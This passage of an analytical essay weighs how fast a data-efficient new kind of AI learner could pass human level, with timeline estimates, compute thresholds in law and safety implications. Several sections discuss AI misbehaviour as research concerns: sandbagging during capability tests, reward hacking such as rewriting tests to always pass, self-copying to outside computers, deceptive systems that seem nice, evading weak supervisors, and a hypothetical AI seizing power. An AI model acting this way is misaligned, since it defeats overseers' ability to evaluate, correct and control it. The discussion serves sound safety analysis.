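These times assume that the first human-level learner already uses the largest available cluster. If Byrnes is right that 2 × 10²² FLOP is enough for human level, 38,000 times as much is about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 38 times the compute used to train GPT-4. A company with large data centres could buy much of that increase at once instead of waiting four years. How fast a system moves beyond human level therefore depends heavily on whether developers first reach that level with an inefficient algorithm on a huge cluster or an efficient one on a small cluster.

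Greenblatt's forecast is more gradual than Byrnes's but still fast. He imagines a company whose AI has just taken over all its AI research. The company can run 20,000 copies of this AI at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. His median forecast is that effective compute grows a millionfold over the following year. In his illustration, the company ends that year with 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, each around 6 standard deviations above the best people.

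### AlphaGo Zero's pace through the human range

Greenblatt's estimate for Go comes from the three-day training run of the smaller AlphaGo Zero. From the plotted curve, he judged that its Elo rating rose from 2,400 at hour 15 to 4,000 at hour 40. In the Elo system, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games. He takes 2,400 to be roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player and 4,000 to be somewhat above the best. The program thus gained about 1.9 standard deviations with 2.7 times as much training, which would be more than 4 standard deviations for a tenfold increase.

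The results in the paper's text fit the later part of Byrnes's reading. After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero went greedily for captures, much like a human beginner, and by 19 hours its play showed a grasp of influence and territory. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, and the World Economic Forum (2017) reported that the best human player, Ke Jie, was at about 3,700. After another 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Doubling the training time therefore took it from roughly the level of the best human to far beyond it, which is the best evidence for Byrnes's analogy.

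However, a single run can exaggerate the return on compute. Training usually adjusts the weights in smaller steps towards the end, which produces a late rise in performance, and no single network size is best for every compute budget. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. Greenblatt would prefer to compare separate runs, each optimized for a different compute budget, but he had no such data.

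Search during play also provided much of the strength. After 40 days of training, the larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated only 3,055. That is lower than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, and well below Ke Jie's rating. Greenblatt suspects that without search the gain might be closer to 1 SD per tenfold increase. A scientist can also think longer about a problem, but has no exact rules with which to test thousands of possible continuations in under a second.

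The run began after people had done most of the research. Go programs had spent many years at amateur level, and DeepMind had built several versions of AlphaGo before it found the simpler method. Byrnes compares those older programs to language models and AlphaGo to the new paradigm that overtakes them. Greenblatt points out that this comparison supports a different forecast from Byrnes's, in which language models first take over a large share of human work and a new method then passes the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute.

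### The general case for gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* makes an argument that doesn't depend on language models. He expects that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will build one that does it fairly well, and people will use it. He counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so the world would already look very different before the fastest change began.

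Christiano also answers the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large improvement in those abilities could appear quickly once it became useful. AI developers are already trying to improve these abilities, so they should find the easy gains earlier. Byrnes could reply that developers are improving language models, and that nobody is finding the easy gains for an algorithm that hasn't been discovered.

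Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because of how people develop and use technology, and a low compute requirement doesn't by itself change that expectation. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark in which Christiano pointed out that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any person at chess. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind as clever as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outcompete people.

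Byrnes argues that people might not use the early versions. Developers who need few chips are under little pressure to earn money for more, and it would make more sense for an engineer to work on obvious improvements than to prepare the current system for customers. Studying the system or worrying about its safety would also take time. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive before the developers have finished testing, though he allows that early versions might make money in robotics.

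These reasons are persuasive if the process takes a few months. Over several years, a company would have time to sell an imperfect product, and competitors would have time to copy it. Byrnes's prediction about use therefore depends on his prediction about speed and can't independently support it. His other answer, that no bottleneck seems slow enough to spread out the progress, is also hard to assess in advance. He admits in a footnote that the obstacle could be 10,000 small problems instead of one large one, but rejects this because he believes in a simple core.

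Greenblatt counts the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence for Christiano's side. We would expect such investment if takeoff were gradual, while the older story of a small team and a sudden jump gives no reason to expect either high or low investment. He thinks this should shift the odds by about two to one, too little to change the mind of someone who started out very confident. The investment is even weaker evidence against Byrnes's version, in which language models attract the money while the dangerous algorithm remains obscure.

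### Many copies that share what they learn

A machine could also pass human level without becoming a better thinker. *Foom & Doom 1* lists, among other advantages, the possibility of copying a system and merging the weight changes from each copy's learning. Copying alone provides more workers, but merging would also give every copy what all the others have learned.

AI developers already do this during training. They put identical copies of a network on many chips, give each copy different data, average the adjustments the copies compute, and apply the average to every copy. AlphaZero pooled experience in a similar way. Thousands of chips played games, and a single network learned from them. A system with continual learning could do the same while it works. If one copy practised law and another repaired engines, a shared network could learn from both.

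A million copies of the system, each working for one day at human speed, would collect about 2,700 years of experience. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, they would use roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half of what was used to train GPT-4, but they would need about a million gaming cards for that day. Even if each copy were only as clever as a competent professional, the merged system could know more professions than any person has time to learn.

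Merging is much harder when copies have learned separately for a long time. Two networks can store the same skill in different connections, so an average of their weights may have neither network's abilities. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the predictions of separately trained networks, but they had to run all of the networks or train another one to imitate the group. Developers could instead collect every copy's experience and train one network on all of it, but that takes additional compute, and the new training can overwrite what the network learned earlier.

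Byrnes's short training times also depend on a form of merging. He expects learning to be more than 100 times faster than in human childhood, partly from faster hardware and partly from running many experiences in parallel. Fitting 20 years into two weeks would take a speedup of about 520 times. Parallel copies can practise different languages or read different books at the same time, but where each idea depends on the one before, as in a textbook, a thousand copies may learn hardly faster than one.

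## What the route means for timelines

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about what happens after someone has a version of the right algorithm. To predict when this route would produce superintelligence, we also need to estimate when someone will find that algorithm, and the usual ways of forecasting AI don't help much with that.

Most forecasters measure current systems, for example by their training compute, benchmark scores or the length of the tasks they can finish, and extend the past growth. This is reasonable as long as the causes of the growth continue. But a record of the best system at each date gives forecasters no warning of a weaker method that is improving faster. Suppose language models score 60 points on some test and gain 10 a year, while an obscure new method scores 2 and doubles its score every six months. After two and a half years, the language models still lead with 85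 points to the new method's 64. Six months later, the new method has 128 points and the language models have 90.

Byrnes thinks even the new method's own scores might give little warning, because a learner that can't copy human answers does nothing impressive until late. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he compares the method's likely status shortly before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming today, which beats a few benchmarks and has some niche uses and enthusiastic supporters, but is otherwise ignored.

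Compute trends can show when there will be enough hardware for a given algorithm, but not when anyone will have the algorithm. If the estimates of how much computation a human brain does in a lifetime are right, GPT-4's training run in 2022 already used more than that, but nobody could use that much computation to make a machine learn like a person.

### Forecasts from people who expect a new kind of learner

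When Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, he answered 5 to 20 years, which means between late 2030 and late 2045. He didn't explain how he arrived at either number.

In a 2025 essay, Byrnes put the timeline at "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050, and stressed that nobody knows. He left the estimate in place when he added a note elsewhere in the essay in July 2026. He answers people who think it is too short by pointing out that language models didn't exist in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023. Much of that time went into building data centres and training experts, and the next method could use both from the start. If people think the estimate is too long, he replies that a hard problem can easily stay unsolved until 2050. He is sceptical of anything under five years because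 of where researchers are now and how fast they have been moving.

These ranges are hard to use because neither man said how likely the true date was to fall outside his range. Silver's position is even harder to turn into a date. Founding Ineffable Intelligence shows that he thinks the idea is worth pursuing now, but he could think that whether he expected it to succeed in three years or thirty.

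Rumours about Sutskever's company also circulated in August 2026. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, Gavin Baker, an investor in the company, said it would launch its first language model within about a week, while Sutskever remained silent. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that the model could update its weights while reading a document. That would be a form of continual learning, but it would not show that the model had needed little data in the first place. An investor's remark and anonymous claims also give little reason to change a forecast.

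### Combining the two routes

A forecast for superintelligence also has to include scaling, because the first route to succeed determines the date. Many forecasts for scaling give earlier dates than Sutskever's and Byrnes's. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. At the same conference, Hassabis and LeCun questioned whether current architectures could reach even human-level general intelligence.

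In November, Patel (2026) hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. Patel, who wrote in June about how much data models need, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

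To add the small-learner route, we can treat the discovery as having the same chance of happening every year. If the median wait is m years, the yearly chance p must leave a 50% chance of no discovery after m years, so

$$p=1-2^{-1/m}$$

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the median time to a discovery is 15 years, which is the middle of Byrnes's range, though he didn't call it his median. A constant yearly chance of discovery would then be about 4.5%, which gives a 37% chance of a discovery within ten years (1 − 2^(−10/15)). Suppose also that scaling has a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence in the same ten years. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.63 × 0.60), or about 62%.

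They probably aren't independent. A more general formula is

$$P=s+(1-s)\,d$$

where s is the chance that scaling succeeds within ten years and d is the chance that somebody finds the small learner in that time if scaling doesn't succeed. Companies whose models stopped improving would move researchers and chips to other ideas, which would raise d. On the other hand, a war or a treaty that stopped scaling could stop much of the other research too. AI agents could also find the new algorithm, and weak agents would be less likely to. Both of these would lower d. In every row of the table, the small learner has the same 37% chance overall.

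| Chance of discovery if scaling fails (d) | Chance of discovery if scaling succeeds | Chance of superintelligence within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5% | 70% |
| 37% (independent) | 37% | 62% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 52% |

The choice of s, the probability given to scaling, matters more than any of this. Byrnes, who rules out scaling, would set s at zero, making the total 37%. For someone who gives scaling a 90% chance, an independent small-learner route adds less than 4 percentage points. Forecasts should change most for people who doubt that scaling will work and haven't considered what else might.

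The example also assumes superintelligence arrives as soon as somebody finds the algorithm. If it took another two years, the upper end of Byrnes's range, somebody would have to find the algorithm within eight years, and the 62% would fall to about 59%. A constant yearly chance doesn't fit what Byrnes said well either. With a median of 15 years, it puts 21% of the probability in the first five years and 31% after 25 years, leaving only 48% for the years in between, the period he called probable. A better model would start with a lower yearly chance and raise it as the field progressed.

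### Does a missing paradigm mean a long wait?

Byrnes agrees that language models are not enough and that superintelligence needs a new paradigm. But he finds it absurd to conclude, as people often do, that it must be too far off to worry about yet. People plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and their own retirement, so even the far end of his range of timelines would justify urgent work now.

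The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the conclusion more directly in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), questioning how big the missing step has to be. The brain is a neural network, so he expects human-level AI to use neural networks too, probably with deep learning. LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, also thinks the first human-level systems may come from deep learning. The new system might then differ from today's only in what researchers have added since 2017, or since 2010.

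Alexander lists the main discoveries behind current models as neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022 and chains of thought in 2024. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that if something has lasted t years, it will probably last about t more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine years, and one as big as deep learning in sixteen.

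He also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be no more than three years for a transformer-sized advance, or five for one the size of deep learning. These figures follow from a common form of the rule, in which the chance that the wait ends within x more years is

$$\frac{x}{t+x}$$

This equals one half when x = t and one quarter when x = t/3. For t = 9, t/3 is 3, and for t = 16, it is a little over 5.

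The rule uses only the time since the last advance, and it would have done badly at some points. In 2009, 42 years after multi-layer networks, it would have given deep learning about a 2% chance of arriving within a year. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given a 50% chance of another advance of that size by 2019, but by Alexander's own account no such advance has come yet. He regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them.

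We can check his figures by estimating a constant yearly chance from the same list. The result depends on which advances we count and where we start counting.

| Advances counted | Rate | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and the transformer, since 1967 | 2 in 59 years | 10% | 16% |
| The transformer, since 2010 | 1 in 16 years | 17% | 27% |
| The transformer, rated chatbots and chains of thought, since 2010 | 3 in 16 years | 43% | 61% |

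Alexander's 25% is within this spread, so it is a reasonable guess, but six events are too few to support a precise estimate. His argument doesn't need much precision, because even a 10% chance within three years is enough to defeat the claim that we can count on the danger being far off because a paradigm is missing.

A bigger weakness is that the forecast uses a list of past advances to predict one particular advance that hasn't happened. Researchers could discover something as useful as the transformer and still lack a learner that starts small, just as mathematicians have made many breakthroughs without proving the Riemann Hypothesis. If two such advances are needed, one after the other, and each has a 1-in-16 chance per year, the average wait is 32 years instead of 16.

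Alexander also argues that companies will switch approaches when they have to. Extra compute still improves language models, so the big companies have little reason to risk a different approach. If those improvements stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already had, and then progress at about the old rate. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the computers now exist.

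This works only if the right idea is already among the alternatives. Byrnes thinks nobody has discovered the algorithm he has in mind yet, so it is unlikely to be one of them. Alexander's argument also implies that companies are putting little effort into alternatives now, so growth in the number of AI researchers shortens the wait less than he suggests.

### How often technologies jump

Other technologies provide a rough base rate for sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including building height, explosive power and the speed of Atlantic crossings. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. They called a jump large if it represented at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

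Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. Each trend averaged about 0.001 such jumps per year, or a 2% chance of one over 20 years. These jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

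AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general. The yearly rate may be too low for the present, because some of the records go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800. Only two of the trends involved AI, the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018 and the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years, although the image-recognition trend had only two years of results before AlexNet. As AlexNet shows, a new paradigm can be extremely important without causing a great jump in what people measure.

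The study's measure of jumps is too coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. At Greenblatt's figure of 15-fold growth in effective compute per year, ten years of progress would multiply effective compute by more than 500 billion. A thousandfold saving in compute would transform the field, but it equals only about two and a half years of progress at that rate, so the study wouldn't count it even as a moderate jump. The study is therefore evidence against the largest jumps, but it is little help in judging whether a jump equal to a few years of progress is likely.

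Some of the jumps were also predictable. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight went about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Someone who followed aeroplanes instead of Atlantic crossings could have seen the jump coming, and someone who followed rockets could have foreseen the jump made by the first intercontinental missile.

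The equivalent for a small learner would be to track data efficiency instead of the records set by the largest models. Progress so far has been rapid in Atari games but slow in the BabyLM Challenge. This method would also miss an algorithm that did nothing useful until its last part was in place. Grace found that 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply had a jump at the same time, so a jump in AI might be the start of a period of faster progress.

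### What the models of 2026 have shown

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Early evidence from the following ten months went against that forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though the figure may be up to 20% too high, according to a later correction. By May, METR had put it at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

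Progress on two difficult benchmarks was even faster. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September with its standard software, and to 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

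These results refute the claim that scaled models had already stalled, and they make it hard to argue that research mathematics or unfamiliar puzzles require a different kind of system. ARC-AGI-3 is especially relevant because players must learn each game's rules from little experience. But GPT-6 Astra was already trained before it played those games, so its scores don't show whether it could have managed with as little data as a child gets, or whether it retains what it learns in a game after the game ends.

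Sutskever's forecast is hard to test against any of this, because he expected the models to keep improving and said companies could earn stupendous revenue even after stalling. Byrnes's forecast is easier to test. He said language models will never, for example, write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. In 2025 he expected to know "quite soon" whether language models can reach superintelligence.

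Suppose building such a company takes one person five years of full-time work, or about 10,000 hours. That is 625 times METR's 16 hours, or a little over nine doublings. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated in 2026 that task lengths were doubling about every four months. At that rate, models would reach 10,000 hours in the first half of 2029, before either Sutskever's or Byrnes's range begins. This extrapolates far beyond anything METR has measured, and it assumes that running a company is like a very long, well-defined task, which Byrnes would deny. If a language model did build the company, Byrnes would be wrong about what language models can do. A small learner might still be possible, but it would be much less likely to become the first superintelligence.

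## What a sudden jump would mean for safety

AI companies test a model before they release it, and usually release new abilities in stages. Governments have added laws that apply to the largest models and developers. These safeguards work best if a system stays much the same after testing, if early versions give people time to adjust, and if dangerous systems take a lot of compute to train. A small learner that improved quickly could fail to meet all three conditions.

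### Testing a system that keeps learning

Safety testers typically check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Their results stay useful for a while because developers freeze the model's weights after training, although better prompts or new tools may bring out abilities the testers missed.

*Foom & Doom 1* points out that a system with continual learning keeps changing, so it might not understand something during a test and then figure it out later. Sutskever's imaginary superintelligent 15-year-old would fail most professional exams on the first day, and the results would be of very little use for predicting what it could do a month later.

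Testers would therefore have to measure how fast the system learns. They could pick a subject it has never studied, give it the materials a student would get, and test it after an hour, a day and a week. For a dangerous subject, they could teach a copy of the system and delete the copy afterwards.

Suppose the system can already do tasks in some field that take an expert one hour, and each five days of practice doubles that length (the numbers are invented). If the skill becomes dangerous at 64 hours, the system needs six doublings, or 30 days. In general, the time is

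$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{L}{S}$$

where S is the length of task it can do now, L is the dangerous length and d is the doubling time. A test on the first day would find only S, which is far below the limit.

Those 30 days are practice time for one copy. If a thousand copies divided the practice perfectly and pooled what they learned, they would finish in about 43 minutes. Practice rarely divides that well, but the result of the test still depends on how many copies will run, how fast they run and whether they share what they learn. The system may also learn faster as it picks up knowledge that makes the next subject easier, so testers would have to keep measuring its learning speed while it was in use.

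The system could also hold back during a test. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the second of Byrnes's two essays, describes how people avoid trying an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. An AI system might likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals. If it avoided them during the test, or didn't try, the testers would underestimate how fast it can learn.

The results of testing a system's intentions also become outdated as the system learns. Byrnes argues that a system with good intentions at one moment in effect becomes a different system later, because learning gives it new plans and new ways of thinking about its situation.

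Some researchers hope that weaker AI systems they trust can supervise stronger ones, perhaps by checking one decision in a thousand. Byrnes doubts that this would work for a system that learns on the job. Suppose the system has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company. A supervisor that hasn't learned the same things can't judge one decision in isolation, so it would have to repeat most of the project. Learning those things might also change the supervisor's own goals.

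Byrnes's objection seems too pessimistic about obvious misconduct. An auditor can spot a payment to a fake supplier without knowing how to run the company, and a supervisor could notice a system copying itself to an outside computer. The objection is stronger for a harmful decision that looks reasonable to anyone without the background knowledge.

### From a straight shot to showing AI early

Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, began in 2024 with a plan it called a "straight shot", in which its first product would be a safe superintelligence. When Patel asked in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe".

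He argues for the plan because market competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs, while a company that sells nothing can concentrate on research and come out only when it is ready. But he also argues that people can't grasp what powerful AI is like until they see it. He says reading an essay that predicts what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, and he thinks even most people who work on AI can't imagine the future systems. A more practical reason he gave for changing the plan is that the research might take a long time.

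Sutskever said he now considers it more important to release AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might affect his company's plans. He predicts that when AI starts to feel powerful, AI companies will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act. The language model his company was rumoured to be launching in August 2026 would fit this change in his views, but another language model might not show people the kind of learner he has in mind.

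Patel made a broader case for early release. He couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

Learning from failures works if people survive them and the next version resembles the last. Both are less certain with a system that learns after release. Sutskever expects such a system's deployment to include a period of trial and error, so deployment would be part of its training. To hold the system's ability at a chosen level, a company would have to control the number of copies, what they remember and whether they merge what they learn, as well as which version it releases.

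Showing the system early could also help competitors. Sutskever thinks they wouldn't immediately know how it worked, but they would know that something different was possible and would try to figure it out. Byrnes expects the jump to be much sharper if others learn how the algorithm works. But if its developers keep this secret, outsiders can't assess the risk or help much with safety. He thinks one group with excellent secrecy and a long lead could use some of that lead for careful testing, but realistically for no more than months.

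Byrnes also argues that a period of weaker AI wouldn't protect people from a later superintelligence. He uses Yudkowsky's term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet, such as poorly secured chips, profitable investments and people who are easy to manipulate. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up these opportunities before a dangerous system appears. Byrnes replies that a more capable system can find more opportunities, so even if mediocre AI systems ran on chips all over the world for five years, a superintelligence could still find many that they had missed.

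Byrnes extends this to any series of steps toward superintelligence. He expects at least one step to give whoever takes it first, or the AI itself, enough of an advantage to overwhelm everyone else. That doesn't follow from the number of steps. If each step were small and several groups took it at about the same time, those groups could defend themselves with systems almost as capable as the newest one. Byrnes replies that this would require far more gradual progress than he finds plausible, so his argument depends on his forecast of a fast jump.

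Sutskever expects several such systems to appear at roughly the same time. He thinks competition will push their owners to specialise, because a rival won't want to repeat all the learning that made one system excellent at litigation, for example. Patel objected that the first company with a human-like learner could have copies of it learn every job. Sutskever also said it would help a great deal if people could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but he wasn't sure how.

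### Laws that look for large models and large companies

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, to follow California's approach closely.

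If a small learner needed 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, as estimates based on a human lifetime suggest, its training would fall well below these limits.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | How far below a run of 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 10 to 100 times |
| California SB 53, heaviest duties | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million a year | 100 to 1,000 times |

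Byrnes's own guess of about 2 × 10²² FLOP is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one.

European law can cover some smaller models. The European Commission's guidelines treat training with more than 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model that generates language or images is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. The Commission can also decide that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk because of what it can do. But someone has to notice the model first, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive.

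Revenue is an even worse indicator of danger in this case. When Patel asked how Safe Superintelligence would make money, Sutskever said the company was focusing on research and the answer would reveal itself. A company funded by investors could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and still fall below California's revenue threshold.

If legislators lowered the compute thresholds, the rules would cover many ordinary models whose developers pose little danger, and might still miss a training run on ten data-centre chips. Byrnes expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks knowing where every giant data centre is and what it is running would help governments only marginally.

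The alternative is to regulate the research itself. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. The research ban would be harder to enforce than the limit on training runs, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can check what a few people are trying out on an ordinary computer.

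Byrnes thinks such rules are so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time, even if they would be a good idea. He can't imagine governments classifying papers about toy models the way they classify nuclear secrets. He also points out that an algorithm spread despite US export restrictions, which a court found unconstitutional.

He also worries that, because public campaigns against AI mostly target language models, researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. He says nearly all the researchers of this kind he can think of already describe their work in safety-related terms, such as "robustness" or "controllability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. The measures he supports are modest, such as a public assurance from governments that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

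### Why a learner driven by reward might want the wrong things

If outside safeguards fail, safety depends largely on the system's goals. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that without some new safety idea, the learner he expects would pursue its goals with complete indifference to whether people live or die. He doesn't believe this about current language models, because he thinks they get their abilities from a different source.

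A language model gets most of its behaviour directly from people, because pretraining teaches it to continue text the way a person would. Most people who write kindly aren't hiding a murderous plan, so a model that has learned to write as they do probably isn't hiding one either.

Byrnes uses a partly invented example to show how much pretraining contributes. A model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a correct proof before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human ratings and 30% after reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. On these numbers, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. The later training mostly makes some of the model's existing habits more common.

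People don't copy what they see so directly. If you see Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream, you learn how to get one, but you have a reason to join the queue only if you want one. Most people also have some desire to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Someone without those drives would find knowledge of other people's wishes and feelings merely useful, as a hunter does with knowledge of what an animal will do next. A learner without imitation or social drives would see people in the same way.

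Such a learner gets its desires from its reward function, which is computer code. Learning programs often exploit mistakes in that code. One program that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. A program rewarded for writing software that passes tests can replace the tests with a command that always reports success. Byrnes calls this outer misalignment, because the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour.

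A correct reward function might not be enough, because a system that plans ahead evaluates its plans with a value function, which only approximates the reward. Byrnes calls this mismatch inner misalignment, and he thinks it is most dangerous when an action can't be undone. The reward normally corrects the value function after a plan turns out badly, but the correction comes too late if the system has already copied itself to an outside computer or rewritten its reward function.

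Developers might instead train a second network to recognise behaviour that people approve of and use its ratings as the reward, as they do for chatbots. Byrnes replies that this works for chatbots because the ratings only slightly adjust a model that already behaves fairly well, and developers limit how far it can drift from its pretraining. A system that learned all its behaviour from the reward would search much harder for weaknesses in the second network. That network also evaluates only behaviour, so it can't distinguish a system that has learned not to do bad things from one that has learned not to get caught doing them.

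The Tetris example and others like it show that reinforcement learners exploit loopholes, but not that they hide long-term plans. A deceptive system would also have to understand its overseers, plan far ahead and want something they would prevent. Byrnes says that, without new techniques, one can be all but certain that a future system of this kind that seems nice is only pretending. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. But the main reason for trusting language models is that they learned from people, and the system he describes wouldn't have, so developers would need another reason to trust it.

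In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt says he thinks much of today's safety work would still apply, including training on human ratings, interpretability (studying what happens inside a network) and control (preventing harm even from a system that may be working against its developers). He also expects developers to use language models as components of any new kind of learner. If he is right, the new system might inherit some of the language models' human-like habits.

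Byrnes doubts that those habits would last. He expects them to weaken, even in language models, under training that rewards success by any available means, and he cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. His argument applies most strongly to Silver's learner, which uses no human data. It applies less clearly to Sutskever's system, because Sutskever hasn't said how it would learn and has suggested that the answer may be to avoid building a reinforcement learning agent "in the usual sense".

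Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, who often compares AI development to evolution. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by producing drives such as hunger that then shaped what people learned. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives themselves. He thinks the genome's instructions for compassion and for following social norms are equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. If so, a small seed could include a good reward function, but nobody knows what those lines would be.

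Sutskever finds the same thing mysterious. It is easy to see how evolution could make people want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical that the nose detects. It is harder to see how it could make them care about their social standing, which a large part of the brain has to work out. He considered whether evolution marked a location in the brain as important, but rejected the idea because some people have had half their brain removed in childhood and still developed all the usual regions in the remaining half.

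### Would good intentions keep up with ability?

Giving the learner good goals at the start might not be enough to keep it safe after a sudden jump. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in situations far beyond their training, but that their alignment, the match between their goals and their makers' intentions, won't carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

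One reason to expect this is that feedback from the world corrects false beliefs much more reliably than bad goals. A bridge falls down if its designer has the physics wrong. But a system can have bad goals and still have accurate beliefs, so its success in new situations doesn't show that its goals are good.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes connects the prediction to continual learning. He thinks a system can go arbitrarily far beyond existing knowledge if it generates new ideas, selects the ones that work and keeps building on them. New ideas can also change what an old goal means in practice. For example, someone who has promised never to lie may learn enough statistics to mislead people using only true statements.

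The same essay presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than ability. This is plausible because judging a result is often easier than producing it. A person who can't cook can still tell whether the soup is good, and an AI system might recognise good outcomes before it had the power to bring them about. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, thinks the two sides differ partly in how much human supervision they assume. That makes sense, since regular feedback could keep the system's goals aligned, while a system that worked alone for months would get little feedback.

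People also disagree about whether a good goal would survive if the system rewrote itself or built a successor. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* compares some moral rules to disgust at touching insects. A person who feels this disgust may be happy to have someone else pick the insects up. An AI system that only refused to commit murder itself might likewise build a successor without that rule.

Byrnes answers that some goals would carry over without making the system ruthless about the distant future. If the system wanted a certain person to end up with power, it might lock him up somewhere safe, seize power and hand it over later. If it wanted him to hold power continuously, it couldn't do this, and it would want any successor to keep him in power too. Byrnes offers this as an illustration, not a plan.

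Sutskever is hopeful for a different reason. He told Patel that AI systems are fragile in their grasp of human values and in how they pursue them, and he asked whether both problems are cases of unreliable generalization. If so, the discovery that let a machine learn as well as a person might also help it learn what people care about. He said nobody yet knows what would happen if generalization were much better.

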